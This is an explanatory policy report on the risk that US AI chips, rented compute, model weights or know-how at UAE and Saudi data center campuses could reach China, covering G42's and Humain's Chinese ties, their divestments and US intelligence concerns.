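# The risk that Gulf AI campuses leak US chips, computing time or model weights to China

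## What is being built in the Gulf, and what could leak?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States and plan to fill them mostly with American chips. An AI data center is a building full of servers whose chips train and run AI models. A campus is a group of these buildings that share power, cooling and network links. Builders measure its size in megawatts or gigawatts because electricity usually limits how many chips a site can run. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 advanced chips.

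The United States does not let Chinese companies buy its most advanced AI chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both trade heavily with China, and some of their technology companies have had close Chinese ties, so critics in Washington worry that a campus in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could supply China indirectly. In export control, this is called diversion, which means moving a controlled item, or its use, to a person or place that the exporting government has not approved. Use matters because a customer on the other side of the world can rent compute, the calculating work that chips do, by the hour while the chips stay in the building.

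### Why Washington restricts the chips, and why the Gulf wants them

Companies make AI models more capable largely by spending more compute on them, and they need more compute every time somebody uses the finished model. Models that write software or sift documents can also help with intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and weapons design. The US government wants to stay ahead of China in these areas, and controlling chips is one way to do that because very few companies can make good ones.

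China makes its own AI chips, but not enough. Just Security's 2025 analysis *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2024 and projected that it would make 400,000 in 2025, all weaker than Nvidia's best. The UAE alone was in line for 500,000 of the better Nvidia chips each year, so even a modest leak from the Gulf could matter to China.

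The US began restricting chip sales to China in 2022. It widened the rules in 2023, and exports to the Gulf then also needed a license, which is the Commerce Department's permission for a particular shipment. Nellis reported for Reuters in May 2025 that the limits covered the UAE because of its close ties to China.

The Gulf governments see AI as a source of income after oil. The UAE aims to draw 20 percent of its non-oil economy from AI by 2031, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by a group of US researchers who visited the country in late 2024. A foreign official cited in the paper called several Emirati leaders "true believers" in AI that matches people at nearly everything. Saudi Arabia started later but is as ambitious. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, aims to handle 7 percent of the world's AI work by 2030, according to Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

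The Gulf attracts American companies with cheap land, plentiful energy, fast construction and local money. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* paired the Abu Dhabi project with Emirati investment in OpenAI's US data centers. Washington would rather the region use American technology than Huawei's.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the Emirati build-out. Its subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centers, and another subsidiary, Core42, sells cloud computing. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund that G42 helped found, has invested in OpenAI's American data centers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42 and heads MGX.

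Because authority is so concentrated, a promise from G42 has the state's backing, and the state can make G42 keep it. But if Sheikh Tahnoon wanted the promise broken, it is hard to see who inside the UAE would stop him.

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for five gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and several US companies would help operate. The two governments reserved the compute for US hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other cloud providers they approve. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

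Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors in early 2026, damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and named the Abu Dhabi site as a possible target in April. The single campus will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), though G42 told the agency that work was going as planned. Dispersal would make leaks harder to prevent because there would be more sites to guard and inspect.

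The first phase, Stargate UAE, stays where it is, near an air base that hosts US troops. G42 is building the one-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. In December 2025 the Emirati official Khaldoon Al Mubarak promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target had slipped to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

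Most of what could one day leak from Abu Dhabi is not there yet. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, still listed the site as under construction on November 23, 2026. The group's undated reading of satellite images showed two partly built halls and no compute running. It projects that the full gigawatt will be ready in early 2028, with computing power equal to about two million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023.

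Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. Chavez expects OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms to run the models and cloud software, and G42 to provide the land, buildings and capital. Microsoft has more control under an older arrangement in the UAE. It bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in 2024 and runs its own cloud inside G42's data centers. The US approved chips for that Microsoft-run facility in September 2024.

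Who owns the cluster matters if US-UAE relations sour. Just Security pointed out that if G42 owned all of it and US companies rented their share, US officials would have the most reason to fear that a single national project would take over all the chips.

### The Saudi sites

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. The state oil company Aramco now holds 49 percent of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), which is a company blog and so a weak source.

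Humain has no single giant campus. It has a string of projects with different partners, and almost all of them are still plans or building sites:

- Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, plans to provide and manage up to 150,000 AI chips in a Saudi "AI Zone", including some of Amazon's own design, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025).
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is to share a site of more than 500 megawatts. Humain said in November 2025 that the site would start with about 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and help to train xAI's Grok models.
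- A program with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts. Of that, 50 megawatts will go to a US customer whose name Humain has not given, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
- At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, builders have started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, as reported in MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
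- In October 2026 Humain sought bids for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

Far less capacity is running today than is planned. Humain's own Nvidia-based cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation in September 2026 and was more than 90 percent full, with 35.1 megawatts planned by 2027, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). Its customers include the Saudi Ministry of Commerce. State loans show the same gap between plans and hardware. Nexithon Technologies describes two from November 2026, one for enough chips to fill 25 megawatts and the other for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt.

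The owner of the chips can sell or move them. The site's operator decides which customers get access, and any models stolen from the site would be the tenant's. The main projects divide these roles differently.

| Project | Owner | Operator | Main user | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft cloud in G42 data centers (UAE) | G42 owns the buildings | Microsoft runs the cloud | Microsoft's customers, G42 among them | US approved chips in 2024 |
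| Stargate UAE | G42, probably including the chips | US firms run the computing, G42 the buildings | OpenAI | Under construction |
| Rest of the 5 GW UAE project | G42 builds; chip ownership unclear | G42 with US companies | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Planning, probably across several sites |
| AWS "AI Zone" (Saudi Arabia) | AWS brings the servers; owner of the buildings undisclosed | AWS | Customers of AWS and Humain | Planned |
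| xAI site (Saudi Arabia) | Joint project; Humain probably owns the first chips | Undisclosed | xAI | Planned |
| Humain's own cloud (Saudi Arabia) | Humain | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies | 1.1 MW running |

### How many chips

The debate began in May 2025, when the press reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to US companies with data centers in the country. Just Security calculated that the finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million chips, more than any other AI project announced at that point.

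The first approvals for the two Gulf companies themselves were much smaller. On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At the Middle East Institute's rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026).

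The figure of 35,000 is out of date for G42, because in July 2026 the US let the company receive chips without individual licenses until April 6, 2027. Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics feared G42 could rent the computing power to Beijing.

### Four things that could leak

Chips, computing time, model weights and know-how, which people often group together as "the technology", could each reach China from these sites. Each kind of leak would require different culprits, and Washington could reverse some of the losses more easily than others.

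Smuggling chips to China would require someone to remove servers from a data hall, or divert them before they arrived, and then ship them to a buyer under false papers. A dishonest employee or freight agent might manage a few crates, but thousands of chips would probably require the owner or the site's managers to take part, or at least knowingly ignore it. The US could respond by halting further shipments, which would hurt a company with a half-built campus, but it could not recover the chips. The loss would matter less over time, because newer chips overtake old ones within a few years. Just Security also raises the possibility that a Gulf government might one day seize the chips on its soil, which would end American control over them even if none went to China.

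CSIS points out that someone can divert a chip's computing power while the chip stays in its rack. A Chinese company, or a front company acting for it, would only need an account. The operator would have to accept it as a customer, knowingly or through careless checks, or an approved customer would have to resell its time. Renting a tenth of a 100,000-chip site for 30 days would provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Of the four leaks, this is the easiest to stop, because the operator can close the account as soon as it learns who is behind it. But the operator cannot take back the hours already used, and the Chinese company keeps any model it trained with them.

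Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A US company that serves its models from Abu Dhabi will normally keep a copy of the weights there, which CSIS warns raises the risk of theft if the data center's security is weak. One hacker or bribed technician with the right access could be enough, even if neither G42 nor the US tenant did anything wrong on purpose. The victim may not notice for a long time because the original stays in place. Nobody can recall a copied file, so the owner can only hope to make it obsolete by building a better model. Sites that train models, as xAI intends to do in Saudi Arabia, could also hold the weights of unreleased models.

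Know-how is the hardest of the four to define. It includes how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, how to recover when some of them fail, and how to train a large model without wasting months of computing time. It can spread when engineers change employers, a supplier's staff visit a site, or organisations do joint research, and much of this may be legal. It can't be taken back once people have learned it, although methods in this field go out of date quickly. People in the Gulf would have to acquire know-how before it could reach China through them, and how much they learn depends on who does the work. Local staff will learn less where AWS runs the machines than where Humain runs its own.

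## What ties have G42 and other Gulf partners had to China?

Until late 2023, G42 ran Huawei equipment in its data centers, worked with Chinese companies on genetics and vaccines, invested in Chinese technology firms and employed several executives from such firms. G42 says it has since cut its AI ties with China, but outsiders can confirm only part of this. The evidence is strongest for the removal of Huawei hardware. The Chinese investments seem to have passed to another Abu Dhabi firm overseen by the same sheikh as G42. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has promised never to buy from Huawei, but its shareholders and the Saudi government still do business with Chinese AI companies.

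Many of these ties could not help a Chinese company gain access to American chips. The company would need a means of access such as equipment on the site's network, staff in the building, an account on the machines, or influence over the people who run them. Selling cars to the UAE or buying its oil provides none of these, although a government that depends on the trade may find it harder to refuse Beijing a favor.

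### G42 before the break

Huawei, the Chinese telecom and computing company, supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment, according to *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023). Of all G42's Chinese ties, this one most directly involved its computing hardware. The Washington Institute, a think tank, explained in 2024 that US officials fear Chinese suppliers can spy on American companies that work in the same networks. Few officials in the Gulf share that fear. The UAE's AI minister dismissed it and said the government was putting safeguards in place.

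G42 has worked on health projects with the Chinese genomics group BGI and the Chinese state-owned drug company Sinopharm. In 2020 it announced a joint Covid detection lab with BGI and ran a vaccine trial with Sinopharm, and it later set up a joint venture with Sinopharm to make the vaccine for the Middle East. In March 2023 it partnered with BGI again on the Emirati Genome Program. That same month the US government put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, which bars American exporters from supplying listed companies with controlled goods without a license. Genetics takes a lot of computing, so a company that sequences DNA for a national program has an obvious reason to want time on its partner's machines.

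Presight, G42's data analysis subsidiary, also agreed to work with the Singapore arm of Tongdun, a Chinese technology firm, on AI for governments and companies. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, found that agreement and many of G42's other links to China when it went through corporate records in late 2023.

G42 was investing in China by 2019, when it put money into HeyGears, a 3D-printing firm in Guangzhou, and Jollychic, an online retailer that sells to the Middle East. Its largest investment vehicle was 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund based in Shanghai, which G42 launched in 2022, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. The fund hired a former head of strategic investment at the Chinese retailer JD.com to run the Shanghai office. Jiemian's *UAE-based AI company invests in ByteDance*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the fund then bought a stake of more than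 $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The fund also invested in a JD.com subsidiary.

G42's $100 million stake in ByteDance drew much of the attention in Washington, but it was too small to give G42 much say in the company, and it gave ByteDance no right to use G42's computers. It did give G42 a financial interest in ByteDance's success. ByteDance is also one of the Chinese companies with the most use for advanced chips, so it would benefit from a friendly relationship with a Gulf cloud company.

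G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has also had business ties to China. He went to college and graduate school in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a software company in Virginia. In 2015 he took over Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name), a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary that year, with Xiao as its executive director, and agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with Huawei. Xiao has since given up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. The Wire China also found him listed as vice chairman of HeyGears.

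Other senior staff had worked in China more recently. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US sanctioned in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Zhang ran G42's own two Chinese subsidiaries, in Shanghai and Beijing. The general manager of the Beijing company also held a post at the old Pegasus subsidiary.

These careers mean that people at the top of G42 had contacts in China, which the company cannot divest. None of this shows that anyone at G42 worked for the Chinese government. Many engineers have moved between American, Chinese and Gulf companies, and a firm that wanted to build an AI business quickly in 2018 would naturally have hired some of them.

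### The House committee's request

In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her department to investigate G42. He asked it to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, and to explain by February 2 any decision to leave one off.

Gallagher wrote that Xiao belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that develop technology with military uses and support human rights abuses in China. He said that G42 still had active relationships with Huawei and BGI, which put American hardware and software sold to G42 at serious risk of diversion to its affiliates in China. He argued that export controls on Huawei would weaken further if Huawei could use advanced hardware and cloud computing through partners like G42, which would not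 require shipping anything to China. He also warned that G42's computers could help BGI analyze genetic data it had collected from Americans.

Gallagher's letter gave evidence of G42's ties to China but no example of a chip, a program or an hour of computing time that had reached China through the company. Gallagher cited newspaper reports, The Wire China's findings and documents that his committee had seen but did not publish with the letter. A claim of a technology transfer became public only in October 2025, and FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) described it as unconfirmed.

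His list of 13 companies also used the word "affiliate" loosely. Five were clearly part of G42's business: Presight, the health company Hayat Biotech, the Inception research institute and the two subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing. Another five were Chinese or Hong Kong companies belonging to DarkMatter, much of which G42 had reportedly absorbed after a hacking scandal in 2019. But HeyGears was a Chinese firm in which G42 had only invested. Beijing Yeecall had supplied technology for ToTok, a messaging app tied to G42 that the UAE used to spy on its users, according to a New York Times investigation.

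A long part of the letter deals with research, which could transfer know-how without any sale. Xiao held a leadership position at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which Gallagher said has extensive relationships with Chinese universities that are under US export controls. G42 had also signed a research partnership with Petuum, an American AI company that has roots at Carnegie Mellon University and received early funding from the Chinese company Tencent. Gallagher asked whether G42 was using such partnerships to pass on technology illegally, but he did not say he knew that it was.

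The committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accused a scientist with links to G42 of stealing military-funded research from a California university. The letter itself does not include that accusation. In it, Gallagher wrote that the scientist had done Defense Department research while taking part in a Chinese recruitment program.

G42 replied that it operated within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries". The Washington Institute noted that the company did not explain what that meant. Contrary to Gallagher's position, Commerce eventually approved chip sales to G42 in November 2025.

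### What G42 gave up

By the time Gallagher wrote, G42 had already begun to reduce its ties to China under pressure from the White House, which had raised its concerns with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He gave both commercial and diplomatic reasons, and said Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI.

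G42 appears to have removed Huawei equipment it had already installed, rather than only promising to stop buying more. One of its representatives told the CSIS researchers in late 2024 that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion. Another admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value, so G42 gave up less than that amount. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers remove Huawei equipment and throw it away.

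That is the best evidence for any part of the separation, because the witnesses came from outside G42. Microsoft did have a stake in the outcome, since it owned shares in G42 and wanted US permission to send chips there. But it also had its own cloud in these buildings, which gave it good reason to care what else was on the network. So the equipment tie seems to have ended, at least at the sites Microsoft saw. No independent body has published an inventory of all of G42's data centers, and Chinese components in cooling, power or security systems would be harder to spot than a rack of Huawei servers.

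The CSIS researchers were puzzled that Beijing had not complained, since China has retaliated against other countries that removed its equipment. They wondered whether its silence pointed to a quiet understanding with the UAE. That is possible, but China may also not have wanted to quarrel with a major trading partner over old servers.

The dates of G42's divestment from China are hard to reconcile. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company had sold its passive stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. Confino still listed the ByteDance shares among G42's holdings on December 7. In February 2024, 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had divested from all its investments in China, and the Washington Institute welcomed the divestment as the tangible result of American pressure.

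But five months later, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (2024) that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the management of 42XFund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate planned to hire a small team to help manage those stakes. Bloomberg described Lunate as part of International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. IHC's majority owner, his private firm Royal Group, was also G42's parent.

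G42's statement could be true if G42 gave up the fund while the fund kept the shares. The fund's statement to the Financial Times is harder to reconcile with what Bloomberg's sources said, unless they were describing old holdings. Neither the fund nor Lunate would explain the discrepancy. The CSIS researchers concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment, which seems right on the public evidence.

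It is harder to say whether the transfer broke G42's secret 2023 agreement with the Biden administration to turn away from China, because Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. G42 complied if it only had to get them off its own books, but the transfer did not stop Sheikh Tahnoon's companies from backing Chinese technology, if that was what the US wanted. Some Pentagon officials already doubted that G42 would ever cut itself off completely from China.

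The sheikh still controls Lunate. In 2026 Circuit's *ADQ chief Mohamed Alsuwaidi steps down to steer Lunate* described it as a unit of the sheikh's Chimera Investment and put its assets at about $115 billion. By then Lunate had also invested in OpenAI, the main American user of the Abu Dhabi campus. Outsiders cannot tell whether Lunate still holds the ByteDance shares that were in the fund it took over.

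Sheikh Tahnoon's funds have also invested in Chinese AI since G42's break with China. He chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), a $1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle*. In January 2026, ADIA was one of the main early investors in the stock market launch of MiniMax, a Shanghai-based competitor to OpenAI, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). ADIA paid $65 million for 3.35 million shares, according to MEXC's *Adia backs IPO of Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2025), a repost that draws on MiniMax's filing.

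That was about a tenth of the $619 million that MiniMax raised (DealStreetAsia, *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*) and less than a hundredth of one percent of ADIA's assets. A fund that size buys shares nearly everywhere, and G42's promises did not bind it. The purchase gave MiniMax no access to chips in Abu Dhabi. But the investment makes it hard to believe that Emirati leaders regard Chinese AI companies as off limits.

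**Research and staff.** G42's promises about hardware and shares did not settle most of its other ties to China. The Covid projects have presumably ended. It is not publicly clear whether BGI still has any part in the genome program, what happened to G42's subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing, or whether Presight still works with Tongdun. Xiao stayed in charge of G42 after the break and became the public face of it.

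Abu Dhabi's government is also building new medical ties with China. In October 2026 the emirate's health regulator finished its first official mission there, with 32 meetings and site visits in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to its press release *Abu Dhabi Health Delegation Concludes Inaugural Visit to China* (2026). The agenda included AI and precision medicine. Most such work is harmless and some of it may save lives. But if a joint project needed a lot of computing, medical research could give a Chinese partner a respectable reason to ask for an account on the campus's computers.

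### The rest of the Emirati state

Emirati officials do not claim a general break with China. One told the CSIS researchers that "decoupling" was the right word only for sensitive technology, an isolated part of the economy. A government strategist said policymakers strongly opposed a complete break. It is unclear where the isolated part ends, and in particular whether it includes the telephone networks and government computer systems closely related to AI.

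The state telecom company e&, formerly Etisalat, has worked with both Huawei and American cloud companies. In 2019 it hired Huawei to build 5G towers, over American objections. In March 2022 the two companies launched a system that puts small cloud computers in the 5G network close to users, a few months after e& launched a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, the month of G42's statement about its investments, e& signed another agreement with Huawei, on saving energy across its networks and data centers. Eight months later it announced a $1 billion cloud deal with Amazon.

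These ties are closer to the AI campuses than any shareholding is. CSIS reported in early 2025 that e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the data centers, but that figure dated from 2021 and may be out of date. A telecom company also carries traffic between data centers and their customers. Encryption should stop a network supplier from reading that traffic, and a Huawei antenna in Dubai does not give anyone access to a server in Abu Dhabi. Contractors are a greater worry. If Huawei engineers work inside e&'s data centers, somebody has to make sure that they never work inside the American ones. The CSIS researchers were unsure how far the energy agreement might affect data centers that US companies run.

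Abu Dhabi's government also used a Chinese cloud. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that TAMM, the government's online services platform, relied on Tencent Cloud. It proposed that the US make Gulf governments switch to American providers as a condition of getting chips. Because TAMM holds data about residents, the tie raises questions about privacy and spying, but it gives China no obvious way to reach Nvidia chips in another company's building.

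The military ties are few but have alarmed Washington more than the commercial ones. In 2021 US authorities revealed that China was building what they believed to be a military facility at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi, a few miles from American forces at al-Dhafra Air Base. The UAE insisted the project was civilian and said it had stopped the work. The discovery helped end talks on selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China, and the CSIS paper warned that this may have let China learn about the capabilities of Western aircraft.

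Neither episode involved AI chips, but the port is the more useful precedent because the UAE and the US disagreed about what the site was for, and the US found out through its own efforts. American officials would probably remember that when judging Emirati assurances about a data center.

Most of the other ties are in trade. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by the Emirati government's estimate. About 60 percent of China's trade with the Middle East and North Africa passes through the UAE, according to its foreign ministry. An Abu Dhabi state fund holds 18 percent of Nio, a Chinese electric carmaker, EnterpriseAM reported in 2026. These ties don't give China access to data centers, although heavy trade does make smuggling easier to hide.

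Trade with China limits how far the UAE will go for Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that economic ties to China make the Gulf states less willing to side with the US on anything beyond core security matters such as arms purchases. Chinese companies have also tried to win back AI business. Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024, and a Microsoft representative complained that it was taking advantage of US delays in approving chips. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that they had been willing to drop Chinese AI because American technology was better. That is a sensible reason, but it would no longer apply if Chinese technology caught up.

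### Saudi Arabia

Humain was founded only in May 2025, so it had no ties with Huawei to cut. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that the company would not buy equipment from Huawei. "I will never do that," he said in October 2025, three weeks before the US approved Humain's first large purchase of chips.

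The promise is easier to check than G42's, because American partners will work at many of the sites and would notice a Huawei server. But it covers only equipment, not AI models. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from MiniMax, the Chinese company that ADIA had backed in January. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that MiniMax started from its own open model, M3, and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic text. The resulting model has 428 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

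Humain commissioned MiniMax to adapt M3, so engineers at the two companies probably had to work together. The tie would be slight if Humain had adapted the model with its own staff, because anyone can download an open model and using one does not by itself send anything back to China. Training on a trillion tokens also required chips, and Dou's report does not identify whose they were or where they were located, though Humain could clarify this. If they were Humain's American chips, a Chinese AI company has already helped use them, openly and for a Saudi customer. If MiniMax used its own machines, Humain's chips were not involved.

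Amin told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that he wants Humain to be a kind of Switzerland for open models. He named the American company Reflection AI and the French company Mistral as partners, and said that open models would guarantee Saudi Arabia's independence whatever happened between the great powers. His wish for independence is understandable, since the US had temporarily cut foreigners off from some American models, but it also gives him little reason to turn Chinese models away.

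Humain's shareholders have longer histories with China. Prosperity7, a venture capital fund of the oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million investment round for Zhipu, a Beijing company trying to build a Chinese rival to ChatGPT. The round valued Zhipu at about $3 billion, and Prosperity7 was the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI company, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024). Prosperity7 was a minority investor, and its share of the $400 million is not public. A person close to the fund said the Saudis did not want Silicon Valley to dominate the industry, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Asia Financial.

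Prosperity7 kept investing in China after that. It led a round of about $73 million for Spirit AI, a robotics company, alongside the venture arm of a Chinese state-owned group, according to DealStreetAsia's *Aramco's Prosperity7 leads $73m financing in China's Spirit AI*. These deals matter more now that Aramco reportedly owns nearly half of Humain. The Public Investment Fund, which founded Humain, also wholly owned an AI company that announced a $776 million joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese firm best known for facial recognition, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia, China Working Closely Together In Artificial Intelligence Life Management Applications*. These ties do not give SenseTime or Zhipu access to Humain's data centers, but they would make it easier for either company to approach Humain.

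Chinese cloud companies are also setting up in Riyadh. BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business, is to build its first physical infrastructure in the Middle East with Mobily, a Saudi telecom operator, in the city, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Tencent Cloud has a Saudi license to serve banks and government bodies, and has invested $150 million in the kingdom so far. Huawei Cloud was already helping the Saudi government build a data platform in 2025, according to Lawfare.

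These clouds would run in their own facilities, separate from Humain's, so selling computing in Riyadh does not mean that a Chinese company is using American chips. But BytePlus has a local office, a Saudi partner and customers whose demand it may not be able to meet with the chips it can get. If it ran short, renting capacity from a neighbor such as Humain would be a normal business decision. Only a rule restricting which customers Humain can serve would prevent that, because Humain's existing promise is about Huawei equipment.

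At the same technology conference in September 2026 where BytePlus and Tencent announced these plans, Humain signed most of its new deals with American companies. In *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*, Dent (2026) reads this as a clear Saudi preference for the United States, and recommends more access to American technology in return for monitoring and enforceable limits on Chinese access. Her reading fits Humain well but the ministries less well. *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, 2026) reports that the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, went to Shenzhen in July 2026 to discuss more cooperation with Huawei on AI and cloud computing. He also met 20 Saudi students who had finished an AI course that Huawei ran with a Saudi foundation, and talked with Intellifusion, a Chinese company, about joint work on chips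 for running AI models.

The Saudi housing ministry's deals with Chinese partners look more like ordinary business. They are worth $507 million and mostly concern construction, although a Saudi company also agreed to develop AI plans with ByteDance (Chang, *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows*). Construction work gives Chinese contractors no special access to Humain's servers. But any AI services that result from the ByteDance agreement will need computers to run on, and in a few years Humain may be the largest local supplier.

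## What did US intelligence agencies report about G42?

Almost everything the public knows about US intelligence on G42 comes from officials, most of them unnamed, who spoke to three newspapers. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US agencies feared the company could pass American technology to China. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported on intelligence from 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and then helped China improve its missiles. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a CIA officer who went to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the US government could trust G42 and ended up helping the company gain its trust. No US agency seems to have confirmed any of the three accounts in public, and none of them involves AI chips leaving a Gulf data center. G42 denies any connection to the Chinese government or military.

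### The warnings of 2023

US officials worried that advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese state through G42, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, which summarized the New York Times story. Two officials familiar with intelligence reports said the genetic data of millions of Americans and others could end up with the Chinese government through G42's dealings with Chinese companies. The CIA had also written a classified profile of Peng Xiao, but its conclusions are not public.

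These concerns were about what G42 might do, and The Decoder's summary mentions no transfer that had already happened. Anyone who knew about the company's Huawei servers and its work with BGI could have had the same worry without secret information. The CIA profile is even weaker evidence, because the agency studies many foreign figures the US government has to deal with.

Still, the seniority of the US officials who raised concerns about G42 suggests that the Biden administration had more than a general suspicion. National security adviser Jake Sullivan raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were among those who led further talks in Washington and Abu Dhabi, and officials brought up possible sanctions.

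G42 did not dispute that it had used Chinese equipment. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the newspaper that the company had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing the equipment, and that G42 complied fully with regulations. Two days after the story appeared, Xiao was asked about it on stage in Abu Dhabi and said he hadn't finished reading it, according to *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023). He insisted that G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but added that once data or models reach a customer, "you don't have that type of control anymore". Any cloud company could say the same, and this loss of control is one way a Gulf campus might leak data or models.

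G42 issued a firmer denial in January 2024, after Gallagher's letter to the Commerce Department. It "categorically" denied the alleged connections to China's government and military industry, according to *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties* (Cabral, 2024). G42 called its partnerships with some Chinese companies standard practice in the technology business. It also said that its strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been to align with its US partners and not engage with Chinese companies.

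That last claim is hard to believe as worded, because G42 launched its Shanghai investment fund in 2022, signed a new partnership with BGI in March 2023 and, by its own later account, worked with Huawei until 2023. Its leaders may have chosen the strategy in 2022 and taken a year or more to carry it out. Either way, G42's public statements about China are not reliable enough to settle a disputed point without other evidence.

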